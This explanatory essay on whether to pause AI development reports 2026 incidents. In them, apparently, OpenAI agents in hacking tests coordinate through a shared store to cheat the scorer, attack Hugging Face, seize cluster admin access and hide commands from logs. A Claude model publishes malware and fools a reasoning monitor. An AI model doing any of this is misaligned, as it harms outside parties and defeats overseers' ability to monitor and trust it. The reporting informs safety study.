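The other case involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. It meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200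 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

Most of the agents seem to have been trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass impossible tasks by cheating. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The attack gave them some private data and full control of a Hugging Face server, but it didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were produced. Between July 13 and 19, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

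More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." One agent paused because the attack was unauthorized, then continued when another posted "GO".

The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out about 5% of the activity they were investigating. They found several errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

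### The argument for better engineering

Some opponents of a pause think these cases call for better test procedures. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, blames human error for incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer, in which testers mistakenly gave models internet access. He accepts that the Hugging Face attack was a stronger example of lost control, but argues that developers should use it to learn how to contain their models. He also argues that a pause would delay medical advances and weaken defenses against hackers.

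A good deal of evidence supports Londoño's position. The damage was mostly small, and all three cases arose in tests or in a company's internal use. OpenAI had switched off many of the protections that its customers' models have. When it later ran similar tests with the ordinary ChatGPT setup, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

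Anthropic's models may misbehave this seriously only under unusual conditions. Anthropic reported in September that it had searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises that one outside partner had built. In each, the model kept trying to solve its assigned exercise, but in one it stopped after recognizing that its target was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly concluded that the OpenAI and Anthropic models seemed focused on finishing their tests, with no sign of independent goals.

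Newer Claude models also did better in AISI's wider test, which put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. If a company can fix a fault this quickly by changing how it trains its models, it is hard to see why a government should stop all training.

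But Londoño's claim about human error relied on an account that Anthropic later withdrew. In July the company said its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded in September that the models were misaligned. They had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. A testing mistake explains how Mythos 5 reached the internet in one of these incidents, but not why it published malicious software there despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is a strong reason to require isolation, but isolation doesn't make the model more trustworthy when someone connects it to the internet on purpose, as AISI did.

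### What small incidents tell us about more capable systems

Supporters of restriction reply that minor damage today is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. In AISI's wider test, Mythos 5 and two other models usually held back from an attack because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. A more capable model would overcome more of these obstacles. OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code more often with each release, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The 32% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its results as fake in 89% of runs, and the model might be more careful on the real internet.

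The improvement in Claude is uncertain for a related reason. The newer models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have behaved well because of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The result also depends on the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30%.

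Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a rate of almost 1% is still compatible with the result. A company that ran a million similar tasks without safeguards could then expect up to about 10,000 attempts. And this calculation applies only to Opus 5.5 in exercises like these. It gives no upper limit for the next model.

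Safeguards can fail too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. The company's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. OpenAI's agents developed a way to run one command while the record showed another. They used it only in small, obvious trials, and in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents planned to deceive the scorer, not people. But a more capable system might use the same trick to deceive people.

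These cases are some evidence that a more capable future system will ignore its limits when they get in the way of a task, but they don't prove that it would cause a catastrophe. Cheating on a test is very different from resisting human control, and Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had any goal beyond the task. Most of the argument for a pause depends on whether a future system could do irreversible damage, and the cases provide much less evidence about that.

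### Misconduct or a fault in the institution?

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* notes that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI recorded came from Mythos 5. Every copy of Mythos 5 came from the same training, so a fault in the model is more like a mistake in what a police academy teaches all its recruits than like one bad officer. AISI's case therefore supports a bad-apple account of AI less than it first seems to. A fault shared by every copy is more dangerous, but in one way it is easier to correct. A police chief has to deal with officers one at a time, whereas a developer can retrain or withdraw a model everywhere it controls the copies.

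The same kind of fault appeared in models from different companies. In AISI's wider test, six of the eight models, including some from Anthropic and some from OpenAI, at least sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning is bad, though they say their evidence is indirect. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack had reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. Anthropic, however, found no increase in biased reasoning during its training and couldn't identify a single cause.

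OpenAI's managers were also at fault. In late May, one of the company's teams had noticed agents using a message board and the internet without permission, but the people who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. They cleared the message board without understanding it, and the tests resumed. A police department that failed to pass on early complaints about an officer would be partly to blame for what he did next.

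The milder structural account therefore fits these cases best. The harm came from how companies ordinarily train, test and supervise their models, and prosecuting users would have prevented none of it. Better engineering could have prevented most of it, and the government could require isolation, monitoring and prompt incident reports. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the companies' findings.

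The case for a government going further and limiting what companies build depends on whether anyone can tell that a new model is safe enough. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which is partly why it supports a coordinated, verifiable way to control the pace of frontier development. OpenAI temporarily restricted its own development, at considerable cost, because of what its models had done. It halted reinforcement learning on its latest models after the Hugging Face attack, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards.

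## If careful developers stop, do less careful ones take their place?

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI halted part of its training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The pause was small, and OpenAI seems to have remained among the leading developers. In November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

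A longer halt might go differently. In June 2026 Anthropic said that developers should have a way to slow down or pause if AI systems start improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks. But it warned that a developer that slowed down alone could make everyone less safe if less cautious ones carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

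Anthropic's warning resembles the version of the police comparison that casts careful developers as the police and reckless companies and hostile governments as the criminals. That version assumes careful developers protect the public from the others.

### What protection careful developers provide

Police officers can arrest a burglar, and they seem to prevent a lot of crime just by being around. Anthropic can't shut down a rival's training run, so any protection it provides is indirect.

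A careful developer can help by finding dangers early and warning people about them. Anthropic did this when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could fix their software. More recently, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other companies jointly urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports the statement and adds that some future AI abilities could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead. A company has to be near the frontier of AI development to give such warnings. But the warnings are needed partly because AI keeps advancing, so they are a weaker argument against a pause that every developer joins.

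Careful developers can also influence their rivals. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) mostly criticizes the company but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. One likely example is Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they can monitor its safety work. OpenAI has made the same commitment, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

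In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) gives another reason for wanting careful companies in front. Monitoring and delays cost money, and he argues that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. He predicts that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) It's not obvious that he is right about the risks, because a company in second place might rush to take the lead, but it would also have one fewer competitor to worry about.

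"Careful" is also relative. In the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, nine of the ten runs in which a model acted against outsiders were by Anthropic's Mythos 5. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and then plans to pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects this lead to be less than a month.

Careful developers also lack the public mandate that the police have. Elected officials give the police their powers and can take them away, and in 2021 Minneapolis residents voted on whether to replace their police department. Nobody outside Anthropic voted on whether it should try to build very powerful AI before its rivals do. In this respect Anthropic resembles the citizens' militia in Ben Pace's drug cartel example.

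In a passage that Lifland quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the government should be able to block a company from releasing a model, or from training it or using it internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This power would make careful developers more accountable, but it would apply equally to reckless ones and wouldn't give Anthropic any authority over them.

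Another problem with the comparison with criminals is that they don't take over the work of police who withdraw from a district, whereas an AI developer's rivals can sell its customers much the same product if it withdraws. Much of the benefit and harm to the public therefore remains, and more dangerous rivals could increase the harm. Opponents of a unilateral pause expect less careful companies to replace careful developers, whereas supporters of crisis teams expect those teams to be gentler than the police officers they replace.

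### The September calls for a slowdown

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026. Dario Amodei first published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that companies needed to slow the development of new models and warned that rogue AI agents might take over the whole internet in as little as six months. About an hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

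Altman and Amodei had agreed to much less than a pause. Altman said that progress would still be rapid, but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety measures take time and money. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). That is a fair criticism of companies that use their rivals as an excuse for doing nothing, but delaying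 one product's release is different from slowing the development of more capable models. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer also suggest that the incentive isn't always strong enough.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the companies. He and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would help America's adversaries catch up. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart.

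Anthropic has since taken a small step towards meeting the dare. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei committed the company to try a 14-day waiting period, during which it wouldn't use a new model to develop more capable ones. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which they estimate would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. By contrast, postponing a single large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue. These are median estimates from a highly uncertain model.

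Within three months of the September calls, the clearest result at Anthropic was a delay of a few weeks at most. This is some evidence that companies will slow down a little on their own. But it is weak evidence about whether they would follow a rival that stopped completely, because no leading company had.

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

At the start of November, Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, which opposed the demand to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He complained that its supporters had "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". The demand applies even to safety researchers, who would have to quit companies they consider better than the competition.

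In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander compares two plans. Plan A, his first choice, is to work for a global pause, which needs public awareness, educated politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped. Plan C, the fallback, is to rely on the companies most concerned about alignment to pause together near the dangerous point and spend their shared lead on safety. Alexander doubts that Plan A will succeed, and he thinks a large share of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C. He argues that Plan C becomes much less likely to work if the leaders and staff who care about alignment all quit those companies.

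He lists four beliefs that could justify stopping alone:

- Alignment is almost hopeless, at least during a race.
- Racing to build superintelligence is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences.
- Each careful company that races uses up valuable time.
- People who quit help to bring about a pause by raising awareness.

Alexander also claimed that rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that have long worried about AI, had reached a consensus in favor of SURA. If he is right, opinion has changed a lot. An earlier newsletter, *ai 132 part 2 actively making it worse*, reported that few effective altruists who feared extinction from AI then favored any pause, and even fewer favored a unilateral one.

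Mowshowitz replied on November 2 that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He accepted that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. He called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought most useful actions help both plans. He wrote that extreme forms of SURA might damage Plan C, while moderate ones would probably help it. Much of this disagreement is about how many researchers resign. A few who resign and explain why could make the remaining staff and the public more careful, whereas a company that lost all its safety researchers would probably become more dangerous.

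The next day, Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments aimed at greater capability. It moves those staff to alignment research and improving its products. If the pause doesn't persuade others to stop, the company starts training again.

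This conditional pause answers Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for a continuing race. It also lets a company define the pause to suit its own teams and then work with others on a common definition. But Irving admits that a conditional pause may be harder to get than a simple one. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. For example, a rival might stop one large training run and quietly expand its smaller experiments.

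Vitalik Buterin objected to Plan C itself on November 28. He compared it with a post by an American tech entrepreneur that openly called for domination, and argued that the two plans were functionally the same despite Alexander's gentler tone. He also used Alexander's own distinction, from an essay in the 2010s, between asymmetric weapons such as logical debate, which favor whoever is right, and symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for either side. Buterin considered a lead in AI a symmetric weapon because it gives power to whichever company has it.

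Buterin's objection is a good reason not to trust every company that calls itself careful. But Alexander can accept it and still say that some companies are more careful than others. Anyone who must choose between two leaders in a race would want the better one to win, even if both are sure they are good.

Alexander answered that he wanted bargaining too, and that his second choice after a global pause was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepted that they might fail to agree, but he rejected asking the better side to "unilaterally surrender" after it had tried its hardest to get an agreement. He used the comparisons with Democratic candidates, the Ukrainian army, nuclear disarmament and honest people on Twitter to make this point.

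On December 3 Pace offered analogies in which the better side's own project is dangerous. Besides the militia, he imagined a world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One country is secretly building enough of them to threaten extinction and seize power, and another starts building them too to get there first. In another analogy, a social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying, and a group builds an equally deadly rival that it promises to fix once everyone has joined. In the last, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of a competitor already building one.

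The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine's army has almost no chance of destroying Ukraine by accident, so it makes sense to want it to win. Pace's analogies are closer if an aligned company's superintelligence has a large chance of killing everyone, while Alexander's are closer if the company can make it safe with a few extra months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei tends to assert, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

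### A game with two developers

A simple game helps show which beliefs matter. Suppose two developers can each race to build a very powerful AI or pause. Winning the race is worth 20 to a developer. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected value of 10. If both pause, they build the AI later and more safely, which is worth 8 to each because of the delay. A developer that pauses while the other races gets no share of the prize.

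A catastrophe would lower each developer's payoff by 100. Its probability is 20% if at least one of them races and 5% if both pause. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the careful developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer races | −10, −10 | 0, −20 |
| Careful developer pauses | −20, 0 | 3, 3 |

For example, if both developers race, each gets a prize worth 10 and an expected loss of 20, for a total of −10. With these payoffs, each developer does best by copying the other, and both would rather pause together than race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if it is sure the other will too.

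The careful developer has three ways to pause. Let q be the probability that the rival also stops if the careful developer stops first. Assume the rival will race if the careful developer races.

An unconditional unilateral pause gives the careful developer 3 if the rival follows and −20 if it doesn't. This is better than racing if

3q − 20(1 − q) > −10

which means that q must be above about 43%.

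In a conditional pause, the careful developer goes back to racing if nobody follows. Suppose that the lost time costs it 2, so that it ends up with −12. The condition becomes

3q − 12(1 − q) > −10

and q only has to be above about 13%. Irving's version is therefore worth trying even if the careful developer thinks the rival will probably keep racing, as long as restarting is cheap and the company can tell whether the rival has stopped.

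A coordinated pause gives both developers 3, and neither has to go first. But the rival has to agree, and it may think that AI is much less dangerous. Let r be the rival's estimate of the risk from racing, and suppose it thinks that a joint pause would cut this risk to a quarter, as in the table. It will prefer a binding agreement to a race if

8 − 25r > 10 − 100r

or r is above about 2.7%. It will keep an agreement that it could secretly break if

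8 − 25r > 20 − 100r

or r is above 16%. A rival whose estimate is between these figures wants an agreement but would cheat if it could, so the agreement needs inspections. A rival that puts the risk at 1% won't sign unless its government makes it.

Real races have more than two developers, which makes it harder to rely on the others to follow if one pauses. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of following, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice, their decisions would affect one another. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it came out, but endorsing an essay is much easier for a company than pausing development.

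The game also shows that a developer's interests can differ from the public's. If the careful developer pauses alone, its payoff falls from −10 to −20 because it gives up its chance at the prize, but the risk of catastrophe stays at 20%. To argue that the pause would endanger the public, Alexander has to believe the risk is higher when only the less careful developer is racing. If it rose to 30%, an unconditional unilateral pause would be justified only if q were above about 61%.

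People who favor SURA can believe the opposite. If one company's departure slows the race, it leaves more time for safety research, and the risk might fall even if nobody else stops. If the risk fell below 10%, the careful developer would do better to stop even if it were certain that the rival would continue. Someone who thinks that alignment is almost hopeless in a race will expect both developers' systems to be about equally dangerous, so it hardly matters which of them wins. For anyone who thinks that building such a system is wrong in itself, the payoffs don't settle the question.

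People also disagree about whether development would restart after a joint pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. Grace thinks the chance of a very long stop is low, because people won't forget about a technology that could do so much for them.

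If a joint pause became permanent, each developer in the game would get 0, because there would be no prize and no catastrophe. This is better than −10, but it would be worse than racing if the risk from a race were below 10%. wolajacy puts a much higher value on superintelligence than the one used in the game, and considers never building it worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

### How quickly rivals could catch up

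If one American company stopped, others could probably replace it quickly. CA23's estimate suggests that Anthropic would lose its lead in less than a month. Most of its customers could switch to rivals' models, and those rivals could hire its staff and rent data centers it no longer needed. In Irving's version of a pause, the company would keep its staff and continue to improve its products, which should reduce this kind of replacement.

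If every American company stopped, most of their replacements would have to come from abroad, especially China. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking tasks. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a newer model in the same series as one of these, compromised the web browser Firefox. The gap may be larger or smaller in areas other than hacking.

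If American companies stopped with a six-month lead, China wouldn't necessarily be six months ahead a year later. Developers who are behind can learn from the leaders' published research and train their own models on the answers that the leaders' models give, which is called distillation. Some people call Chinese developers who do this "distillation attackers". Buterin finds the accusation hard to take seriously and sympathizes with developers of open models. Distillation works only while there is a better model to copy. Once Chinese developers caught up, they would have to make new discoveries themselves, so their progress might slow. But the chance to take the lead might persuade China's government to spend much more on AI.

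Amodei's limit would allow America to slow down by several months if its lead is that long. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He therefore sees a pause partly as a way to convince China that America is serious about an agreement. His plan is Irving's conditional pause applied to a whole country. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

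Limited access to computer chips could make replacement much slower. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. American export rules limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, although the rules have changed several times and smugglers have got around them. If American companies stopped using their computing power, another American company could rent it, but a Chinese developer couldn't simply take it over. If developers in both countries stopped, few others would have enough chips to take their place.

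## Would enforcing limits on AI create a power that is itself abused?

A government that limits AI development needs people to track chips, inspect data centers and punish anyone who breaks the rules. Like police officers, these people would have power that they or their superiors might abuse. Someone who wants smaller police forces because officers abuse their power therefore has a reason to worry about AI restrictions too.

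### What enforcement would involve

Most plans begin with the advanced chips that developers need, because so few companies make them. Governments could require sellers to register every advanced chip and owners to report every transfer. They could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer, and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the message goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Smugglers couldn't make a chip in Shanghai answer a message from Virginia that quickly.

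A chip's location doesn't reveal what its owner is doing with it, so inspectors would have to visit data centers or check companies' records of how they use their chips. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. A law could forbid any training run above a certain number of calculations. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold to decide which developers have extra duties. Companies that exceeded the limit could pay fines or lose the right to buy chips, and executives who hid a training run could go to prison.

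Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, proposes much stricter enforcement in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Under his proposed treaty, governments would collect all specialized AI chips in a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. If North Korea built a secret data center with stolen chips and ignored every diplomatic warning, the countries behind the treaty would destroy it with conventional weapons.

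Chip inspectors would deal mostly with large companies that can afford lawyers, whereas police officers stop people on the street. This should make abuse by inspectors rarer and easier to challenge. But the companies' products may soon affect nearly everything people read and do, so a government that controlled those companies could use their products to influence everyone.

### Patel's argument about vague terms

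Dwarkesh Patel, who would ban harmful uses of AI but leave its development alone, fears this kind of control. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he predicts that people will rely on AI for information, business and advice on how to vote. He therefore thinks a regulator's power over AI would greatly tempt a would-be despot, especially if that power depended on terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" or "autonomy risk".

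He gives three examples of how a government might use these terms. It could call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs are misguided. It could treat a model that refuses to help with mass surveillance as a threat to national security. And it could ban any model with its own sense of right and wrong as an autonomy risk, because such a model might disobey orders.

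Patel cites as a precedent the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting the phone records of nearly everyone in America, arguing that some of them might prove useful. A secret court approved the program, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

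This argument closely resembles the case for defunding the police, because Patel expects officials to abuse a power and concludes that they shouldn't have it. People who oppose defunding usually answer that a city should write better rules for its police and punish the officers who break them. To be consistent, they should at least consider the same answer for an AI regulator. They could reply that police forces already exist and demonstrably prevent murders, while nobody knows how much good an AI regulator would do. The distinction is fair, but it relies on doubts about the regulator's usefulness and not on the risk of abuse alone.

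Patel admits he has no good alternative. He thinks some regulation is probably inevitable and could help companies adopt costly safety measures together, but he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government wouldn't be tempted to abuse.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

In 2023, two critics of a long pause went further than Patel. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued that an indefinite pause would probably fail eventually without a worldwide police state. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban would make permanent tyranny much more likely. She considered such tyranny a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

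They worry that research could move to countries with weaker rules, so the ban would have to apply everywhere. They also worry that algorithms could improve until someone could build a dangerous system on a home computer, and then the authorities would have to watch every home.

How soon this happened would depend on how fast research continued under the ban. Suppose, as an invented example, that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that better algorithms halve the number every year. Training one would take about 100 chips after ten years and a single chip after 17. If the ban slowed research so that the number halved only every four years, it would still take about 18,000 chips after ten years, and the number would take 40 years to fall to about 100. A ban on large training runs could therefore begin with a few inspectors and need far more intrusive enforcement later.

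Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this worry in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that treaties on nuclear arms didn't lead to totalitarianism. Since training a leading model still takes enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, they think a ban today would intrude on ordinary people no more than controls on nuclear technology do. They would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so the ban wouldn't hand the technology to the state.

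They accept that in ten years someone might be able to do serious AI research on a laptop, so they propose stopping AI development now, including work on better chips and algorithms. This answers the objection about home computers, but it makes the ban much broader, because the authorities would have to control ideas as well as machines. The United States has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret since 1946, even when a private citizen comes up with one, and it hasn't become a police state. But far more people study machine learning than bomb design, and most of what they know is already public.

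Other supporters of a long pause think ordinary regulation could be enough. After the United States created its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s, stricter safety rules helped make reactors so expensive that utilities ordered almost none for decades. Nuclear research seems to have slowed in other countries too, and none of this required a world government. If investors and researchers left AI for other industries in the same way, algorithms would improve more slowly and the ban would stay enforceable for longer. This is a good reply to people who think a ban would fail within a few years. The argument is weaker for a ban that has to last for centuries. A secret AI project would also be easier to hide than a reactor and potentially much more profitable.

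How much people fear enforcement also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this point in the discussion below Tabarrok (2024), *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He thought that rules strict enough to satisfy people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80% might themselves cause one, either by leading to totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Suppose a ban halves the risk of extinction but adds a six-percentage-point risk of permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes are equally bad. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 80% without a ban, the ban removes 40 points of risk and adds six. For someone who puts it at 10%, the ban removes five points and adds six, so that person should oppose it.

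AI could also lead to tyranny without any ban, by giving a ruler soldiers and censors who never refuse an order. In the same discussion, one commenter claimed that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Wei Dai answered that he arguably had and his parents definitely had. He supports a pause partly because he thinks advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely, and he wants time to work out how to prevent it. On his view, the six-point figure in the example should be lower and might even be negative.

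### Yudkowsky's case for law over private force

Yudkowsky agrees with libertarians that all law ultimately depends on force. But he thinks a good state's force differs from a bandit's because people can predict it and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows nobody will shoot them for not paying. Even an unjust law is easier to live under if people can learn what it forbids.

He uses this distinction to reject private violence against AI companies. Private violence frightens people because they can't tell where it will come from, and he thinks it also wouldn't work. If an attack ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, so only a rule that applied to every developer could stop them all.

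Yudkowsky's treaty meets his own standard less well for countries that refuse to sign it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and all three built them without being bombed for it. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a missile could destroy a data center in a country that stayed outside the treaty. The country's leaders could predict the attack and avoid it, but they would have had no part in making the rule. Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks the alternative is extinction, but someone who doubts that will see powerful countries imposing their fears on weaker ones.

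### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a good example of what Patel feared. Their dispute began over a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War asked Anthropic in late 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to give in. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

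Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work.

The government could have bought AI from someone else. Patel says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned down the deal, because an army can't depend on a supplier that might cut it off. But he objects to the government trying to destroy a company for refusing its terms.

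Anthropic sued under two laws in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the first law allowed. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, most of it based on the fear that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press.

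On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which Congress passed in 2018 to protect government systems from sabotage and spying. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the law's definition of a supply chain risk lists sabotage, malicious functions and stolen data, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that this covered only people with hostile intentions. The majority used a dictionary definition of "manipulate", to arrange, operate or control something skillfully, and decided that the company's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that a contractor could now count as a risk just for enforcing limits in its contract that the department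 considered unreasonable.

The technology industry group CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, as Patel had. But the majority had some reason to worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't perform some national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic can't alter a model already running on the military's systems, but it does train each new version. Even so, the department could have addressed this risk by choosing another supplier.

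The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. He noted that the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

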